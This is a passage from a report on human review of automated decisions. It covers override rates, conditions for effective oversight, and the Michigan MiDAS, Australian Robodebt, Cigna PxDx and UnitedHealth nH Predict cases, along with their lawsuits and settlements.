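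### What an override rate can show

The figure most often reported for systems in use is the override rate, which is usually low. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, software used in Spain to assess the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the software's recommendations in 95% of cases. *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that prison staff in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, which estimates whether inmates will reoffend, in about 3% of cases. From 2014 to 2019, employment offices in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that advisers changed the category in fewer than one in 100 cases.

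It is tempting to conclude that these reviews were nominal, but reviewers should also agree with a machine that is nearly always right. The override rate combines three quantities:

**override rate = error rate × correction rate + (1 − error rate) × false override rate**

The error rate is the share of the software's outputs that are wrong. The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers fix, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that they change. Very different combinations of these rates can lead reviewers to change the same share of decisions. In each row below, reviewers change 5% of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions (the figures are invented).

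| Software and reviewers | Wrong before review | Corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, alert reviewers | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, passive reviewers | 4,000 | 500 | 0 | 3,500 |
| Accurate software, random overrides | 500 | 25 | 475 | 950 |

An override rate of 5% is ideal in the first row. In the second row, it leaves most mistakes uncorrected, as it would with software as inaccurate as Michigan's benefit fraud system. In the third row, review nearly doubles the number of mistakes.

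A higher override rate would not settle the question either. In their guidance, European and British data protection authorities treat constant agreement with the software as a sign that decisions are in fact solely automated, which gives operators a reason to want some overrides on record. Green objects that if software needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. In the Uber case, the court would have needed to know both how often the risk team overrode the fraud flags and how many of the flags were false.

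The EDPS reports that advisers in Poland had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override the software. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Many advisers therefore probably accepted categories they would otherwise have questioned, which would help explain the low override rate. This evidence does not show how many of the categories were wrong.

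An operator can measure the correction rate directly by planting cases with known answers. Airport security does this with threat image projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners then learn whether they caught them. Anna's bank could do the same by adding 100 loan files with known mistakes to its reviewers' work. If the reviewers caught 12, the bank would know that its low override rate did not show that its software was good. The test also keeps reviewers alert, which is hard to do when real errors are rare.

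### Conditions for effective review

Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed four conditions that a human overseer has to meet. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise them as follows:

- **causal power:** the reviewer has the means to step in and prevent harm;
- **epistemic access:** the reviewer knows enough to recognise a problem and deal with it;
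- **self-control:** the reviewer is in charge of their own actions, and not, for example, exhausted or drunk;
- **fitting intentions:** the reviewer is motivated to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues consider all four necessary, so strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. Polish advisers had the formal power to change a category but often lacked the knowledge and time to use it. The hiring and lending professionals could choose whichever applicant they liked, but they had little reason to put fairness first.

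The EDPS uses nearly the same list in its guidance but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that reviewers can override the system when appropriate without fearing the consequences. The change matters because reviewers can try to arrive at work rested and sober, but only their employer can make it safe to disagree with the software.

Most of the guidance is therefore for organisations, which should give reviewers decent working conditions and enough time, train them on examples of the system's failures, and have outsiders audit how far they depend on the software. Where reviewers rely on it heavily, the EDPS wants the operator to treat the system as if it were fully automated. This is close to the position of Lazcoz and de Hert, who would use the operator's records to decide whether Article 22 applies. However, the EDPS says its document is not a legal interpretation, so ignoring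 it does not in itself break the law.

These conditions also show why a mandatory signature is a poor test of oversight. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person whose input a process needs to produce any decision from a person who can correct a process that would otherwise run without them. An employee who has to click "confirm" on every refusal is the first kind, and many people read Article 22 as requiring this role, but the employee may not know whether a refusal is right. Baum and Laux stress that even a person who can correct the process provides effective oversight only with the capacity, information and authority to intervene.

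### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the reverse, where the human nearest to a failure takes the blame and the technology is protected. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) warns that this arrangement can keep faulty systems in use.

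Green describes an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the officers for not investigating properly. The police chief agreed, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have done better, but they had not chosen to buy the system or to use it in a city with a large Black population when it was known to have low accuracy on Black faces.

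Chiodo and his co-authors sort the failures of human oversight into five groups: faults in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and the outside circumstances. Disciplining a reviewer addresses at most one of these. They also note that the more closely a human and a machine work together, the easier it is to explain how they reached a decision, but the harder it is to say who was responsible for it.

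Reviewers feel less responsible when the system leaves them no choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored an autonomous delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. They had up to seven seconds to select an action. A simulated AI blocked the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

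Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than those in the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. They also made more accurate decisions, as expected, because the only action left was the right one in the first nine situations. Narrowing the choice to four or two actions did not significantly improve accuracy. All participants could also reject every action offered, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and approving or rejecting a single recommendation evidently did not feel like much of a choice.

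Participants who could take only one action felt less responsible, but they held the system's developer no more responsible than the other participants did. The experiment measured participants' own judgments, so it does not show whom a court or an employer would blame, and it did not measure how responsible participants held the operator. It does suggest that a reviewer who can only approve the output may reasonably feel that the decision was not theirs, even though they are officially recorded as having made it.

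Nominal review also appeals to operators because it gives them an employee to blame. Strict liability removes much of that appeal, because the operator pays even if it can blame a careless reviewer.

### Can better conditions improve review?

Green doubts that training and design could fully solve these problems. Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" in 1983.

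That goes too far, because a reviewer who is worse than the software in general can still have relevant information that the software lacks. Anna's reviewer could be very bad at predicting who repays loans and still see that a debt belongs to another woman. Green, whose evidence is generally bleak, mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of possible child neglect. An evaluation there found that staff overrode many of the software's errors.

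Training helps with some mistakes. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced the automation's failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. Skitka found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, since a trained person can learn to question a recommendation, but nothing prompts them to act when the system gives no alert. Benefit offices and banks have the same problem when their software wrongly clears someone.

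Skitka found that pairs made as many errors as people working alone, which casts doubt on another popular remedy, adding a second person. The EDPS recommends a "four-eyes" check for critical decisions and suggests that the two reviewers can work in sequence or separately. Separate judgments seem better, because a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval has one more reason to agree.

Green considers it promising to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's, and cites experiments in which this improved results. It also lets the operator compare the two judgments and see how often the software changed the reviewer's mind. But if an employee has to assess each case from scratch, the operator loses much of the saving that led it to buy the software.

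Explanations have a mixed record. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations for antidepressants did more damage when they came with simple explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. The two results are hard to reconcile on whether simplicity helps. An explanation may help if it makes an error quicker to check, and do harm if it only makes the output sound convincing.

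Better design is little help to a reviewer who has only seconds per case, as doctors at the health insurer Cigna reportedly did. In workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. An operator could organise review this way, but would first have to find out where its software tends to fail.

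Human review can be improved, but nearly every improvement requires the operator to spend money or time, and a right to human review does not by itself give the operator a reason to do so.

Participants in the experiments also checked outputs without hearing from the person concerned, so review under Article 22(3) could work better than the experiments suggest. The Joint Research Centre even limited its software to the information that the professionals could see, so the professionals had no extra facts to contribute. Someone who contests a decision usually brings such facts. Skitka's students had accurate gauges but often failed to look at them, whereas Anna would tell the reviewer where to look. Reviewers who handle complaints probably also see a higher share of real mistakes than those who check every file, which makes it easier to stay alert. The correction rate after a complaint could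 therefore be much higher than in routine checks, and the best evidence on it comes from actual appeals.

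## Benefit fraud systems in Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare department both replaced checks by officials with an automatic calculation, accused large numbers of people of owing money, and later had to repay many of them. Both operators were government bodies, which pay compensation out of taxes, so it is less obvious that liability will make them more careful. Michigan reviewed its past decisions and published the error rates, which few operators do.

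### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Under Michigan law, unemployment fraud requires an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional falsehood or omission. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which went live in October 2013, could look for overpayments but had no means of establishing intent. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it produced findings of fraud anyway:

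1. MiDAS compared each claimant's benefits with the wages that employers reported for the quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them equally over all 13 weeks.
2. If someone had drawn benefits in a quarter with wages, MiDAS flagged the case and sent a questionnaire to the person's online account or last known postal address. The email that announced an online questionnaire did not mention fraud.
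3. The person had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. MiDAS treated silence as intentional fraud. It did the same if the person ticked "I needed the money" as a reason for claiming, even if they had also denied giving false information.
4. MiDAS issued the finding, usually at night, and demanded repayment plus a penalty. For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment.
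5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then intercepted tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

The agency's notice in Khadija Cole's case said she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014, which suggests that the system had divided a quarterly total by 13. It calculated an overpayment of $362 a week, or $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so she may well have worked in some of those weeks, but an average could not show which ones.

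Employees could carry out most of these steps themselves, but they used the same decision trees as the software. It was also hard to tell whether an employee or the software had decided a case. Another claimant, Hyon Pak, had answered the agency's questions on paper in 2012. In December 2014 an employee entered those answers and opened the case, and about four hours later MiDAS closed it with a finding of fraud, but an employee swore that she had decided it herself.

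### The state's own error rates

In August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing the unappealed fraud findings from this period. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Original decision | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
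| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The August figures are better because they cover the whole review, but people more often quote 93% and 44%, which Associated Press (2017) reported together in May 2017. The 93% came from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, as Associated Press had reported that January. The 44% does not match the agency's announcement of the same day. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives 47.5%, or 6,872 of the 14,454 staff-involved cases reviewed by then. The final rate for staff-involved cases happened to be 44%.

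The error rate was about half as high in cases with human involvement, but the comparison can't show that human involvement caused the difference. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and they may have received the ones with better evidence. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to answer the questionnaire, whether or not the person had done anything wrong. The US Department of Labor found that most of the computer-decided fraud cases it examined rested on such a failure, so the 85% partly measures how often the agency had unlawfully based fraud findings on unanswered questionnaires.

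Even the division into two groups is doubtful. The final review classed 64% of the cases as decided by computer, but the agency had estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might be "auto-adjudication" as the claimants in one lawsuit used the term.

A reversal also did not always mean that the person owed nothing. In most reversals, the agency decided that the person had been overpaid but had not intended to deceive it, which spared them a penalty that could be four times the debt. Even so, the agency could not defend 44% of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled.

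The review is also a good test of the right to appeal. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases from the period, and nobody appealed another 62,784. If every appeal had succeeded, about 10% of the wrong findings would have been corrected, which is also the uptake in the hypothetical loan example. Many people learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline, often because the notice was in an online account they had stopped using.

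In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions they heard, including decisions unrelated to fraud. The agency explained that hearings often brought out facts it had not had. This supports the view that review works better after a complaint than as a routine check, although 41% is only the rate at which judges changed decisions, and the number of decisions that were wrong is unknown.

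### Who paid in Michigan, and when

Claimants first sued agency officials in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August. It agreed in a February 2017 settlement to review the old findings and suspend collection. By August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Refunds did not compensate people for lost homes, bankruptcies or years without the money. Grant Bauserman sued for damages for such harm in September 2015. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while the protest was pending. It declared its findings "null and void" on 30 September, three weeks after he sued, and returned the money.

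In July 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled four to three against the state's argument that it could not owe damages for breaching its own constitution. The majority held that people can recover damages for a constitutional violation unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. It also held that the state is liable for violations by its agents, whether or not they were following official policy. Two of the dissenting justices objected that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The third would have applied an older multi-factor test and refused damages in this case.

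The ruling addressed whether Bauserman could bring such a claim, and the state settled for $20 million that October without a trial on the facts. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the legislature had set aside the money, so Michigan's taxpayers funded the settlement.

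Few of the people affected received any of the settlement money. Claimants had to act within six months of losing property, so the settlement covered only people from whom the agency first collected on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). Bauserman's lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, count more than 3,000 recipients in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, while the agency initially estimated that more than 40,000 people had been affected. The average payment was therefore less than $6,700 before legal fees.

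In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants sued individual officials and the contractors behind MiDAS. In 2019 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit let a due process claim proceed, but the claimants then failed to win class action status because their experiences differed too much. In June 2023 the same court dismissed the claims against the last two officials. Its decision, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), was based on qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case had made clear that such notices were inadequate.

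The contractors did not have that protection. FAST Enterprises had built the software and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, had recommended the income-spreading policy, though both maintained that the agency had made the decisions. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that they settled in January 2024. No court therefore decided how much a vendor owes when a system it built to a government's specification turns out to be unlawful.

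### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared welfare recipients' declared income with their tax records and calculated what they supposedly owed. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If a recipient did not supply better evidence, the system assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

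Suppose Ben earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, and then loses his job. For the remaining 13 fortnights he has no income and correctly receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

| Income used | Income per fortnight on benefits | Benefit due per fortnight | Alleged debt for 13 fortnights |
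|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$0 | A$550 | A$0 |
| Yearly average | A$1,000 | A$100 | A$5,850 |

The average moves half of Ben's wages into the months when he had none. It would have been accurate if he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The method therefore fails for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits. Ben can clear himself with payslips, but he may have to find them years later. Before Robodebt, officials would normally have investigated the discrepancy themselves.

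The Australian government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people through the robodebt scheme, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. News reports have linked the scheme to several suicides.

### The lawsuits and settlements

In November 2019, the Australian government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that averaged income alone could not establish her debt under the scheme. The court declared the debt invalid, and the government stopped relying on averages alone.

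A class action was already under way. The government settled it in 2020, and the court approved the terms in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the A$112 million, which included legal costs, compensated people for interest on the money taken from them. The government also agreed not to pursue the invalid debts. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* reports that the whole 2020 deal was worth more than A$1.8 billion, so most of its value must have come from refunds and cancelled debts.

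The settlement predated the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, which reported in July 2023. Its findings led the claimants' lawyers to appeal in September 2024, with new evidence for a claim of misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or recklessly ignored the possibility. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and up to A$73.5 million for administration and legal costs.

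Justice Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, almost seven years after the government conceded the legal point and up to 11 years after the first debts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration". The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered and puts the average payment at A$3,800. Uptake again limited who benefited, because people who did not register by 6 March 2026 would receive nothing, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

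### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not permit income averaging of this kind. The proposal to Cabinet did not disclose the problem. The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* says the referral accused him of knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled.

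The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report*, published in March 2026, found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reports that she had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, during its 2017 investigation of Robodebt. Both had retired, and the NACC saw too little admissible evidence to support criminal charges.

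The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the NACC also cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

The test for corruption is narrow, and both adverse findings concern deception. An official who honestly carried out an unlawful calculation would not be found corrupt. A separate taskforce applied the public service's code of conduct and found 97 breaches by 12 current and former officials. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the Department of Human Services, committed 12 of the breaches, including failing to make sure that anyone sought legal advice on the scheme.

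### Does paying change a government's behaviour?

Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion by The New Daily's count, about three times what it recovered from recipients. A company that expected such a loss would have a strong reason not to start a scheme like this. But the expected-penalty formula in the loan example assumes that whoever chooses the safeguards also pays for errors.

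That link is weak in government. Ministers could count Robodebt's projected savings in their budget straight away, and their political opponents had to pay the largest compensation bill a decade later. Announcing the 2025 settlement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies of the former Liberal government". The settlement cost her government money but also gave it a chance to discredit its rivals.

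Both systems also stopped before the people harmed received damages, so damages don't explain why they stopped. Michigan ended automatic fraud findings four months after the first lawsuit, and Australia stopped averaging when it lost the legal argument. A court's power to declare a method unlawful was more useful here than its power to award money. But damages are worthwhile even if they deter nobody, because the people harmed should not bear the cost of the government's mistake.

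The evidence on later behaviour is mixed. Michigan banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. Yet in 2024 a court gave preliminary approval to a $55 million settlement over the same agency's demands for repayment. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024), the agency had ordered people to repay benefits before determining whether they had protested or appealed in time. This closely resembles what happened to Bauserman. The agency apparently kept collecting before checking for protests or appeals, even after it gave up the automatic findings.

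Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that Australia's NACC considered existing reforms sufficient to prevent a repeat of the corrupt conduct and made no recommendations. The Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (2026) cites an Ombudsman report that found six years of non-compliance with social security law at the same agencies. This is a political party's statement and doesn't show that anyone has revived income averaging, but it is a reason to doubt that a very large bill made the agencies careful about the law in general.

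Making officials pay personally would better direct the penalty at those responsible, but it could make them afraid to approve anything new. Michigan's officials had immunity. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, lost her post in January 2017 and moved to "special projects".

### Could an official have stopped an unlawful rule?

Human review would probably have prevented many of Michigan's fraud findings, because a person can assess intent, which MiDAS could not do. Before MiDAS, the agency's staff had been reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too punitive. The same district court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* records that CSG advised the agency to reverse this culture. CSG also wanted an examiner to review each recommended decision, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval to override the software. This rule would have discouraged overrides, much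 as local managers did in Poland.

Human review was much less effective against income spreading. In the agency's interim review of cases with staff involvement, 72% of the reversals came from averaging quarterly wages, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Staff had applied the agency's rule in those cases. Only about 13% of the cases reviewed were reversed for any other reason.

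An Australian official who checked Ben's debt by repeating the calculation would have got the same A$5,850. An official required to obtain his payslips would have found no debt, but that requirement would have replaced the rule and eliminated most of the savings.

Independent reviewers identified the legal error. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government accepted the results for those individuals but continued the scheme for two more years. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other recipients could not rely on them. By not appealing, the government also avoided a court ruling that would have applied to everyone.

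Officials inside the operator had mixed success in challenging the system. The district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* reports that Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the Michigan agency's policy group, recommended against using the decision trees for fraud, and that his advice "went unheeded". But Moffett-Massey had MiDAS's automatic findings switched off in August 2015, after staff who had seen enough cases to notice a pattern told her that it was finding fraud too often. She was not persuaded that the practice was illegal, and was still disputing that with the Department of Labor the next month.

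## Health insurance denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and the insurer often has to provide a second human review if the patient appeals.

An insurer can refuse to pay before or after treatment. For routine services, the doctor usually treats the patient and then sends the insurer a claim with codes for the diagnosis and the procedure. For expensive or lengthy care, the insurer often requires prior authorisation, meaning it has to agree before treatment starts. It may review a long stay again while the patient is still in the facility. If the insurer refuses a claim, the patient is left with a bill, but if it refuses authorisation, the patient can be left without care unless they can pay for it themselves.

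Some denials are for administrative reasons, such as a missing code. The harder disputes are about medical necessity, meaning whether the patient's condition justifies the treatment. Traditionally, a nurse screens these cases and a medical director, who is a doctor working for the insurer, decides them. Software can approve simple requests, flag codes that do not match, or predict how much care someone will need. After a denial, the patient can usually appeal to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer.

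### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna drew up a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. Software turned down claims that did not match the list, and medical directors signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Former employees said the directors did not see patient records. Cigna sent each director a monthly scorecard of cases handled, and one director rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

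This goes beyond automation bias, because even a very alert doctor could not have found a mistake in a file that nobody opened.

Cigna wanted such a system because denying a claim with a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had paid many claims worth less than that. The duty to have a doctor review each denial had therefore protected patients mainly by making small claims too expensive to deny, and PxDx removed that protection. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, far too little to pay for a proper review.

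Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, appealed his. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment by approving correctly coded claims automatically, and never stops anyone from getting care because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in the lawsuit that followed, Cigna disputed the figure of 1.2 seconds and said its directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also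 denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Even by Cigna's account, the directors mostly checked the same codes against the same policy as the software. They would nearly always have reached the same result, like an Australian official who recalculated a debt from averaged income. Cigna's better argument is that it may have been entitled to refuse many of these claims. The speed of the reviews shows that they were nominal, but ProPublica gives no error rate, so it is unclear how many patients should have been paid.

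### The Cigna lawsuit and the limits of ERISA

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their main claims rest on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law that governs most private employers' benefit plans.

ERISA combines operator accountability with a right to review. A company that decides claims under a plan is usually a fiduciary, so it must follow the plan's terms and act solely in the members' interest. Section 503 also gives members whose claims are denied a right to a "full and fair review". Under the Labor Department's rules, the reviewer on appeal cannot be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. The reviewer must consider the claim afresh and consult a health professional if the decision depends on medical judgment.

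The plaintiffs said their plans promised decisions by a medical director. Cigna replied that its directors did decide, because they used the software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this reading, finding that nobody could reasonably interpret the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This is close to the Amsterdam court's view of Uber's risk team, although the American judge relied on the wording of the plan and assumed for now that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

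The claim for breach of fiduciary duty therefore survived, but only for three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna produced evidence that it had not used PxDx on the other three plaintiffs' claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. The court also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. One plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, would have been too late anyway. Cigna denied his claim in 2018, and his denial letter mentioned PxDx, but he said he learned about it from ProPublica's article five years later.

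Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs request class action status by 29 October 2026, with further briefs into March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the patients sued.

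Even if the plaintiffs win, Cigna might owe little per patient. A member who proves a wrongful denial under ERISA can recover the unpaid benefit and sometimes legal fees, but no punitive damages and generally no compensation for getting sicker without treatment. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court stopped members from suing for such losses under state law.

The expected-penalty formula shows that wrong denials can be profitable when few patients appeal. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $350 test, 5% of patients appeal, and all of them win. The insurer expects to pay $17.50 per wrong denial and keeps the other $332.50. Wrong denials would stop being profitable only if the insurer owed at least $7,000, or 20 times the price of the test, after each successful appeal. This leaves out the cost of handling appeals and the loss of customers annoyed by denials.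 In many employer plans, the employer pays the claims and the insurer only administers them, so the saving goes to the employer.

The fiduciary claim is more useful for changing Cigna's practices, because the court held that the plaintiffs can seek an injunction against the way the company handles claims. Quoting an earlier case, the court reasoned that paying one person's benefit does not fix a faulty method. An injunction could protect members who never appealed, though it would not compensate them for past denials.

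Fiduciary duties can also push an administrator towards more denials. Emerson (2026) reports in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* that six employers have sued UnitedHealth over allegedly improper approvals and undisclosed fees in plans the employers fund themselves. If such suits succeed, an administrator could owe an employer for every wrong approval, while a wrong denial would still usually cost the administrator no more than the original benefit.

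### nH Predict and UnitedHealth's nursing home patients

The software in the UnitedHealth case, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility by comparing them with similar past patients. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, uses the tool. The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over.

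*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth let the nH Predict algorithm overrule doctors.

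UnitedHealth Group disputes this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who review each patient's clinical information and do not rely on nH Predict. The tool helps coordinators plan for a patient's discharge and choose when to review whether the stay should continue.

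If this is accurate, the doctors' review is far more serious than the review under PxDx. But the software could still increase denials without any doctor reading its output, because a patient risks losing coverage each time a coordinator reviews the stay. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Such a target would discourage coordinators from using their power to approve longer stays.

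A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This suggests the software may have increased denials, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the effect of nH Predict alone cannot be determined from the increase.

### Which claims against UnitedHealth survived

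In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let two of the plaintiffs' seven claims against UnitedHealth proceed: breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The other five, including insurance bad faith and unfair competition, failed because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. The court can compare that promise with what UnitedHealth did without deciding whether any patient should have had more care.

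As with Uber, the case against UnitedHealth could therefore depend on whether doctors really made the decisions, rather than on whether the denials were medically correct.

UnitedHealth had also argued that the patients sued too early because none had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal. The court excused them, partly because delay could irreparably harm people who needed care immediately. For the purposes of the motion, it also accepted the allegations that UnitedHealth answered successful appeals with new denials until patients gave up, and that it paid the few claims that got near the end of the appeals process, which kept them from reaching a court. If the plaintiffs can prove this, a patient could win an appeal and still get only a few more days of care.

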